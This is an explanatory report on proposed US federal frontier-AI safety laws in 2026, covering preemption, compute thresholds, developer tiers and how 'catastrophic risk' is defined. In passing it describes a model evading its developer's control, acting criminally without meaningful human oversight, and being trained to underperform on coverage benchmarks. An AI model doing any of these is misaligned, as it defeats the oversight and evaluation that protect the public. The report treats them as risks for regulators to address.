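# Narrow federal safety floors for frontier AI: biological, cyber and critical-infrastructure misuse

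## What a narrow federal floor is and where the proposals stand

A narrow federal safety floor for frontier artificial intelligence (AI) is a type of US law, proposed but not yet enacted, that would bind only the developers of the most capable AI models, address only the gravest harms those models could help people cause, and let states require more. These harms are chiefly biological weapons, cyberattacks, and attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and hospitals. By early December 2026, members of the House of Representatives had introduced one bill close to this description, the FRONTIER Act. Its Democratic co-author had proposed a revision, and another group of members had published the outline of a second bill, the SAFE AI Act.

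Most US texts define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The number of operations is a rough proxy for how capable the model is likely to be. Few companies can pay for training on that scale. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that a June 2026 draft would cover.

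The central duty in these bills concerns a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it looks for in its models, at what point it treats a capability as a serious risk, what safeguards it then adds, and how it decides whether to release the model. Several developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite or drop them at will. A statute would make the framework compulsory, and the stronger versions would make it a federal offence for a company to depart from its own published framework.

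### Floors and ceilings

Several states have their own frontier safety laws, so a federal law has to specify what happens to them. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, and the minimum wage is an example. The federal minimum has been 7.25 dollars an hour since 2009. Washington State requires more than 17 dollars, and employers there must pay it because the federal statute expressly allows higher state minimums. Georgia's statute sets 5.15 dollars, but most workers there are still entitled to 7.25. If Congress had instead set a ceiling, which states may not exceed, Washington's higher wage would be void and no state could require more than 7.25 dollars.

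A floor for AI would work in the same way. Developers would have to meet the federal duties everywhere, plus any stricter duties in states that imposed them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that state laws more protective than the federal bill would stand, while weaker ones would be overridden. Safety laws are harder to compare than wages, however. A wage of $17 is clearly higher than one of $7.25, but two safety laws may differ in many ways, and somebody has to decide which protects people more.

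A law can be narrow or broad, and either kind can be written as a floor or a ceiling. A narrow law deals with catastrophic misuse and little else, while a broad one may also cover jobs, children's safety, privacy, copyright or political bias. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrow in the harms it covers, but it is a ceiling within that field because it stops states from adding duties of their own. People in the debate often confuse the two choices and assume that a narrow bill must place few limits on the states.

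The two choices still affect each other. If the federal law is a ceiling, its breadth largely determines how much state law it preempts, so critics of preemption have reason to want it narrow. They no longer have that reason if the law is a floor, and its breadth then depends on how much Congress can agree on.

### From the 2024 Senate framework to the FRONTIER Act

The narrow approach has a bipartisan origin in the Senate. In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published a framework for what they called extreme AI risks. They limited it to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats and left all other concerns about AI to other laws. Within that scope, they proposed extensive federal oversight of large purchases of computing hardware, the training of frontier models and their release, for which a developer would have needed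 a licence.

In December 2024 the four senators, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned the idea into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later. State law played little part in the discussion because no state had yet enacted a frontier safety law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed the first serious attempt, SB 1047, that September.

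The next notable Senate bill also focused on frontier models but covered a wider range of risks than the 2024 framework. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced model without taking part. The senators' concerns included weaponization, loss of control over a model, civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market.

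Newsom signed California's SB 53 the same month, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. Since then, anyone drafting a federal frontier law has had to take a position on those three statutes.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. One of its four titles covered frontier safety; the others covered the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use or deploy them. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) said the draft would "federalize"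 the California, New York and Illinois laws, but Roll Call pointed out that the bill makes no distinction between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

Critics opposed the draft immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor built by the states into a "federal ceiling". Hendrix reported that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

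Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) explains that they did so because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The frontier safety part became the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July.

The break-up also changed the substance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version of 23 July, addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of property damage. Its limits on the states are correspondingly narrower. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting.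 They would keep their authority over, among other things, the protection of minors, the conduct of companies and people who use AI, and their own governments' purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes this as matching preemption to the functions the federal law would perform, and names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the target.

Some critics of the June draft now back the bill, including Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. Rep. Trahan's office credits the narrower preemption for the group's change of position. Supporters also valued the preemption that remained. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement on the site Capitol Releases. That is an argument for a ceiling, and the members who signed the July text did not agree to a floor.

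Trahan moved to a federal floor on 19 November, when her office released a section-by-section account of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision replaces the July clause on state law with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision also widens incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

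On the same day, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. (Senator Mark Warner's AI framework of July 2026 contains a different proposal with the same short name.) In the release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican wants a floor for reasons of state autonomy. The legislation is fairly narrow in the sense used here, because it concerns frontier models and the companies that build them, although the release calls it broad and ambitious. How narrowly it will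 define the harms depends on the bill text, which the sponsors have not yet published.

The comparison below sorts the main House texts of 2026 and includes a Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, for contrast. Her proposal combines AI auditing for political bias with children's online safety and protection against digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

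| Text | Scope | What happens to stricter state laws | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft, March 2026 | Broad | They fall only where they conflict with the federal act | Broad, without a general ceiling |
| Great American AI Act draft, 4 June 2026 | Broad | They fall for three years if they specifically regulate model development | Broad, with a temporary ceiling |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, 23 July 2026 | Narrow | States may add no new substantive duties for developers in three areas | Narrow ceiling |
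| FRONTIER Act, November revision, 19 November 2026 | Narrow, with added duties on self-improving AI | They survive if they are more protective | Narrow floor |
| SAFE AI Act outline, 19 November 2026 | Frontier models; exact harms await the bill text | They survive | Floor |

Sponsors describe only the two proposals of 19 November as floors, and neither exists as full bill text. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the only one a committee could take up and vote on as it stands. Without a date, "the FRONTIER Act" could mean a bill that would override California's law or one that would protect it.

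### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and also to the Science Committee, on the day it was introduced. In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, and he told an industry conference that the pieces of the old draft could be recombined in time for a December floor vote. There is little sign that the House kept to that schedule. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November account goes from the bill's introduction to Trahan's rewrite without mentioning a hearing, which suggests that none took place.

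The partnership behind the bill is also in doubt. Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes as of 1 December, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. They disagree over the central trade in the July bargain, in which developers accepted federal audits, incident reports and possible emergency orders in return for a single set of rules. A floor would keep those duties without giving developers the single set of rules.

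Less has emerged from the Senate. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles for legislation on 7 October. The principles are not a bill, but they include prompt reporting of serious AI incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Any legislation the committee's Republican majority had planned for this year would have to start again in January under Democratic control.

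Current federal arrangements are voluntary. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Some of the accord's provisions, especially outside auditing, resemble those of the FRONTIER Act, but no court can enforce the accord and a company can leave at any time. The accord also leaves state laws in force, because an agreement between a president and companies cannot preempt them.

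The midterm elections of 3 November changed the outlook for a federal floor more than anything that happened in committee. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator and wants federal safety requirements with independent verification, is among the new House members. With this majority, Trahan no longer needs Obernolte to pass a floor through the House.

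A bill that passed the House would still have to pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. The president could still veto the bill, and an override takes two thirds of each chamber: 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, well beyond what Democrats hold. Trump's White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a floor that lets states add their own requirements. Republican supporters such as Maloy therefore matter more to a floor bill than their number suggests. Crowell & Moring, writing for clients two weeks after the election, saw openings for bipartisan legislation but called its scope and timing uncertain.

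Some in the new majority also want much more than a narrow law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to guard against its risks. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans a bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement. A narrow floor could lose support to these proposals or become the compromise between them and the administration's position.

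Little time remains for these proposals in the present Congress. The AI measures with visible momentum concern chip exports to China, and members of both parties want to attach them to the annual defence bill. H.R. 9925 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, with or without changes, but each would need a new number, committee referral and list of co-sponsors. Trahan therefore need not amend the July text of the FRONTIER Act. She can file the November revision as a new bill, and Obernolte will have to decide whether to put his name to it.

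## Which models and developers would be covered

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the computing used to train a company's models determines whether the Act applies, and the company's revenue and development spending determine how many duties it has. The November revision could change either test, but its full text has not yet appeared. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office refers to frontier models in its release on the SAFE AI Act but gives no threshold.

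### The 10^26 threshold

In the July text, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, the threshold of 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications) applies only to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model that only designs proteins therefore falls outside the Act, however much computing it took.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the 10^26 threshold before any of the current bills did, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in later US bills to that order. The California, New York and Illinois laws all use 10^26, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Utah's HB 286 also used it but died in the state senate this year, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

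A developer can estimate a model's training compute with a short formula. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The total is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta reported.

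Suppose a company trains a model of 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, operations, which is 4 percent below the threshold. The company then improves the model with further training that uses 10 percent as much computing as the original run. The July text adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications to the original run, so the total rises to 1.056 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. An extra 4.2 percent, or about 1.7 trillion tokens, would have been enough. A developer this close to the threshold has to keep track of the computing it uses for training after release as well as before.

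Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those should be counted in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high.

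Outsiders often don't know these numbers, so they estimate the total operations from the hardware instead. If 50,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and run at 40 percent of that speed for 60 days, they perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, the run would cost about 144 million dollars. This leaves out salaries, failed experiments and data, but it gives a rough idea of the money needed to reach the Act's lowest tier.

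The definition does not fully settle which computing counts toward the threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. The July text counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which seems to include producing those attempts. It has no explicit rule for computing that a developer uses to generate training data with a separate model, or for runs that it abandons. Those amounts could decide whether a model near the threshold is a frontier model.

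### Three tiers of developer

Any entity that has trained a frontier model, or begun to train one, is a frontier developer, whatever its size. The July text adds two higher tiers. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Companies apply these tests on the first day of each month and include their affiliates. Duties range from basic reporting in the lowest tier to continuing outside assessment in the highest, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

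The revenue figure counts all of a company's sales, while the spending figure counts only AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. Revenue of $50 million over three years is less than $17 million a year, a small sum for a company that can afford frontier training. In the middle tier, the $1 billion spending test is therefore usually harder to meet. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defends this design in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, saying that tying coverage to development investment confines the Act to a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups.

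The June draft of the Great American AI Act relied on revenue alone. Its upper tier began at $500 million a year, in line with the state laws. It also required revenue above $50 million for a company to count as a frontier developer, which no state law does, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. Three hypothetical companies, each with one model trained on more than 10^26 operations, illustrate how much the change from June to July matters.

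| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | July text | June draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30 million dollars | 400 million dollars | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| Birch | 900 million dollars, spread evenly | 2.5 billion dollars | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, below the upper tier |
| Cedar | 20 million dollars | 12 billion dollars | Frontier developer | Not covered |

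Birch earns $300 million a year, too little for the June draft's upper tier but more than enough for the July text's middle tier. The July text is less strict at the top of the scale. The June draft required every company in its upper tier to have a licensed outside verifier, but under the July text a company with $1 billion in annual revenue and $5 billion in total spending would not need one.

Cedar has spent more than the very large tier requires, but its money came from investors and doesn't count as revenue. Because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests, Cedar lands in the same tier as Alder, which has a thirtieth of its budget. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, calls this a loophole and proposes that either test should be enough for the very large tier. Cedar falls even lower than his example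 suggests, because it lacks the 50 million dollars in revenue needed to be a large developer.

King's amendment would cover both Cedar and a bank with 6 billion dollars in revenue that spent 200 million dollars on one frontier model. A spending test alone would put Cedar in the top tier and the bank in the bottom one. Ventures like Cedar are rare, but Safe Superintelligence had raised about 3 billion dollars by spring 2025 without releasing a product. Such a company could pass the spending test for the middle tier and still fail the revenue test.

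A developer with little revenue but a rich parent company would normally still be covered, because affiliates' revenue counts. But the July text defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, omits a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, and a few added words would fix it.

### How well training compute tracks danger

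The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers plan training runs months ahead, so they can tell before a run starts whether the Act will apply. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The threshold also excludes nearly every AI company without requiring those companies to test their models. And larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

The relationship between training compute and capability weakens as training methods improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.5 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 in 27 months. The estimate is rough (their range runs from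 5 to 14 months), and it concerns how well models predict text, not how much they help an attacker. But even at the slow end of the range, the compute needed for a given capability would fall each year, so a fixed threshold would miss more of the models that have it.

Distillation makes the problem worse, because a small model trained on the outputs of a large one acquires some of the large one's skill with much less computing. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1's help. The smaller models had much of R1's ability in mathematics and programming. Under the July text, the computing that went into the large model does not obviously count towards the small model's total.

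The Act requires a large developer's safety framework to apply to each of its frontier models, so a distilled model below the threshold escapes this requirement even when its developer is covered. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, S6953 as the New York State Senate published it, addressed this by treating any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The drawback is that this rule would treat a small model that does little more than summarise email the same as a near-copy of the frontier model.

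Developers can also improve results after training ends. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better on hard problems when they have more computing power. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes a million tokens therefore performs about 2 × 10^17 operations, or one part in 500 million of the threshold, and none of these operations are training. The July text counts the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the computing that customers later use to run it.

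Surprisingly, given all this, the Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation, and would have to review them at least every two years to decide whether "an increase is warranted". The same provision directs the Under Secretary to match the thresholds to the models that present catastrophic risk, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. An Under Secretary who concluded that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover them.

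King wants the Under Secretary to be able to raise or lower the threshold. Allowing only increases has some advantages, since it leaves Congress to decide whether to regulate more companies and lets a start-up plan a training run below the threshold without worrying that an agency will lower it. But the July text already delays any change by at least 180 days after the final rule, which would also give companies notice of a reduction. If Ho and colleagues' rate held, the computing needed for a given capability would fall to an eighth of its level in the two years between reviews. Given that pace, the start-up's interest in certainty seems to justify a longer notice period rather than a ban on lowering the threshold.

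### How many models and developers exceed it

No US agency appears to publish a count of models above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and most leading developers no longer disclose their training compute, so the available figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that works from public evidence, estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, exceeded the threshold several times over.

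*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts with 90 percent confidence that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. This is the best argument for a power to raise the threshold, which would otherwise come to include ordinary models. It is compatible with King's argument for a power to lower the threshold, because cheaper computing lets more companies exceed it while better methods make models below it more capable.

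Companies are easier to count than models because one developer may train several. Hendrix named five American firms that the June draft would likely cover, but the list is incomplete and includes no foreign companies. The July text would eventually produce better data because large frontier developers would have to register and the Under Secretary would keep a public registry, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The total would still be uncertain because companies in the lowest tier would not have to register.

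### Other ways to decide coverage

A law could cover models according to what they can do. Testers would check, for example, whether a model can give a novice useful help with a pathogen or break into a well-defended network, and the duties would begin if it could. This approach targets the danger directly and would cover a small, efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But the results come only after training, when a developer may already be using the model internally or someone may have stolen it. Someone would also have to test the models of companies that the law doesn't yet cover, and a weak test, or a tester who doesn't know how to draw out a model's abilities, would wrongly clear a dangerous model. The current bills use compute to determine which developers must look for dangerous capabilities, and the developers' own tests to determine which safeguards follow.

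King suggests a more mechanical version. The Commerce Department would choose a set of demanding benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores, and the law would cover any model that scored high enough on any one of them or exceeded the compute threshold. Scores are easier to collect than expert judgments, and the department could replace obsolete benchmarks. It would have to do so often, because models can reach the top of a test within a year or two, and questions leak into training data. A developer could also try to avoid coverage by training its model to do badly on the listed tests, but this would not help if the model already exceeded the compute threshold of 10^26.

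Congress could instead leave the choice to an agency. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to the article, the bill would have the Commerce Department write regulations for "covered foundation models" with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. Officials with access to classified information may know of dangers that a public benchmark would miss, and they can change a regulation faster than Congress can change a statute. But this approach would create uncertainty for developers. A company might learn late in a project that its model needs review, and an administration could use a loosely defined power to favour or punish particular firms.

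The European Union uses both a compute threshold and case-by-case designation. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure. A developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. The hypothetical model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which the July text would narrowly exclude, is at more than nine times the EU threshold.

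CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models than any current US state law. The wider coverage helps if dangerous capabilities are spreading to cheaper models, but it burdens developers unnecessarily if most models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are harmless. Kumar and Manning expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, roughly twice as many as above 10^26. Designation lets the EU cover an unusual small model without lowering the threshold for everybody, but it works only if the Commission's staff notice the model in time.

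Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a regulator could easily manage. But a model does not become safer because a competitor has trained a larger one, and a developer would have to know its rivals' training compute to know whether its own model was covered.

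A bill can also set its coverage threshold in dollars instead of computing power. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would cover systems trained with more than 100 million dollars of computing at US cloud prices, if an operator offering the system to others had earned at least 500 million dollars from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that this revenue test would exclude unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model involved in the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed that intrusion two days before the bill's introduction. The test would also exclude any product in its first months on sale. The July text has no revenue condition, and its lowest tier applies as soon as a company begins to train a frontier model.

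Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would combine tests of computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, revenue and research spending. Anthropic, which would itself be subject to such a law, does not fix the numbers in its outline. Coverage would depend largely on whether the law requires all of the tests to be met or only one. Each added test gives developers another way to avoid coverage if all are required, as Cedar's case shows, but brings in more companies if one is enough.

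### Open-weight models, fine-tuning and foreign developers

The July text's definitions make no exception for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Deploying a model includes making it available to others for "modification" or "copying", which is what a weight release does. The text also lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. A company that first offers a frontier model through its own servers and publishes the weights a year later may therefore have to issue a new public report on the model then.

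The revenue tests could still favour a company that gives its models away. Such a company would stay in the lowest tier if it spent 1.5 billion dollars over three years and earned 40 million. Open-weight developers that belong to large groups, such as Meta, would not benefit. Control after release is a harder problem, because a developer can correct or withdraw a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies from other people's computers. Someone who only runs a copy has not trained a frontier model and so has no duties under the Act.

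The July text is less clear about people who modify a copy of a model. Suppose a small company downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on legal documents with a further 10^22. The text counts the original run as well as any modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, the small company has trained a model whose total exceeds 10^26 and is therefore a frontier developer, even though it added less than a hundredth of a percent to that total. On another reading, the company trained only the modification, and the original developer alone is responsible. The second reading fits the sponsors' stated aim of sparing small innovators, but it would leave a gap. If one company trained a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and another trained it further, past 10^26, neither would be covered, because neither would have performed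 10^26 operations itself.

The Under Secretary would have to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment, which could settle part of this. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a precedent. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the model of 9.6 × 10^25 operations, that would be 3.2 × 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Companies that only build applications on a frontier model, or rent out the chips for training one, are not frontier developers under the July text. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have put obligations on computing providers, as CSIS notes.

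The July text's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on nationality. A frontier developer is an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese or French company that sells access to a frontier model to American customers would have the same duties as OpenAI. A company that deals with no one in the United States would probably not be covered. It is less clear whether the definition covers a company that only posts model weights for free on a website Americans can reach.

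Enforcement is the larger difficulty. US courts can collect a fine from a foreign company with American offices or bank accounts, but they have little power over one without them. Many foreign models would also be too small for the Act to cover; DeepSeek-V3, for example, was below the threshold by a factor of thirty. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act, which he introduced on 1 October with the New York Republican Nick LaLota, would restrict buyers instead. It would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reports. Private companies and individuals in the United States could still use these models.

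## How the bills define catastrophic risk

The July text would require the companies it covers to look for one kind of danger, which it calls catastrophic risk. The same definition determines what outside verifiers assess and when the Secretary of Commerce may restrict a model. Harms that don't meet the definition are mostly outside the Act, although developers would also have to report some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, before anyone is harmed.

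In the version that the U.S. House of Representatives published, catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

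- gives someone assistance that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon (the weapons route);
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight or intervention, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it (the unsupervised-crime route);
- evades the control of its developer or user (the loss-of-control route).

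Much of this wording matches California's SB 53, and the two definitions open with nearly identical words, according to CounselStack's copy of the California statute. How California officials and courts interpret those words could therefore influence how a federal law is read.

### Foreseeable, material and caused by the model

In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position could have expected that kind of harm, even without predicting how it would happen. "Material" is harder to define. In securities law it describes facts that would matter to a reasonable investor, and in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Supreme Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. The July text gives no minimum probability.

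The July text lets developers choose their own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would issue. Those requirements would have to address thresholds that exclude unlikely but much deadlier incidents. For example, a developer that ignores anything with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year would count a model with a 1 in 100 annual chance of an incident that seriously injures 60 people, but not a model with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an incident that kills 100,000. The expected toll is 0.6 serious injuries a year from the first model and 10 deaths a year from the second.

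The risk can come from a model's development, storage, use or deployment. Storage matters because thieves could copy a model's weights from a badly protected server and use them in an attack. Use includes what the company does with a model it has never released.

The definitions section does not define "materially contribute". The phrase plainly covers more than sole causes, so a developer would not be exempt just because a criminal made the final decision. How to count victims is less clear when the model only makes an attack worse. If an attack would have injured 40 people without the model and injures 70 with it, the model contributed to an incident with 70 victims, which exceeds the limit, but added only 30, which does not.

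### How large the harm must be

The bill requires more than 50 victims, so exactly 50 would not meet the casualty threshold. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office says "50+" and "$1B+", which is slightly looser than the bill. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would qualify. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

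The definitions section also leaves "serious injury" undefined. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, severely injured about 50 and caused temporary vision problems in nearly a thousand others. Counting only the deaths and severe injuries gives a total of about 63, while including the vision problems gives more than 1,000. A slightly smaller attack could fall on either side of the limit, depending on how doctors and lawyers classify the injuries.

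Property includes intangible property, such as trade secrets, but not the lost value of shares. Many of the costs of a large cyberattack fit neither description. UnitedHealth put the cost of the 2024 ransomware attack on its Change Healthcare unit at about $3 billion in response costs and lost business, which a court might not treat as "damage to, or loss of, property". The July text also has no separate test for disruption of critical infrastructure, so a power cut counts only if it injures enough people or destroys enough property and the model's part in it fits one of the three routes.

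The thresholds have changed from bill to bill. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to harms causing at least $500 million in damage, according to CSIS, and other state bills initially set the threshold at 100 deaths. The final text of SB 53 lowered this to 50, and New York and Illinois later adopted the same number. A high threshold keeps a federal law out of ordinary product-safety disputes, but none of the bills includes a reason for setting it at 50 victims.

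Sponsors added the single-incident requirement between June and July. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the Great American AI Act draft lacked it, unlike the state laws. The July text does not define an incident, and leaving such a term undefined can lead to expensive disputes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center fought its insurers over whether the two plane strikes counted as one insured event or two. Juries in 2004 reached different answers for different insurers, largely because the policies were worded differently.

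### What the model must do

The weapons route in California's SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The July text adds cyber weapons but does not define them, and it replaces the test of expertise with a test of public availability. In both texts, this route excludes help with guns or conventional explosives, regardless of how many people it might kill.

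The unsupervised-crime route depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful" human oversight. If an employee approves 500 of a model's actions an hour, she has about seven seconds for each, and a court could decide that her oversight isn't meaningful. A hacker who directs a model step by step exercises a good deal of oversight, so his attack would have to fit the weapons route instead. The list of crimes omits arson and sabotage. It includes murder, but murder normally requires a state of mind that nobody knows how to attribute to a model. A court would presumably consider whether the same act would be murder if a person had done it with the usual intent.

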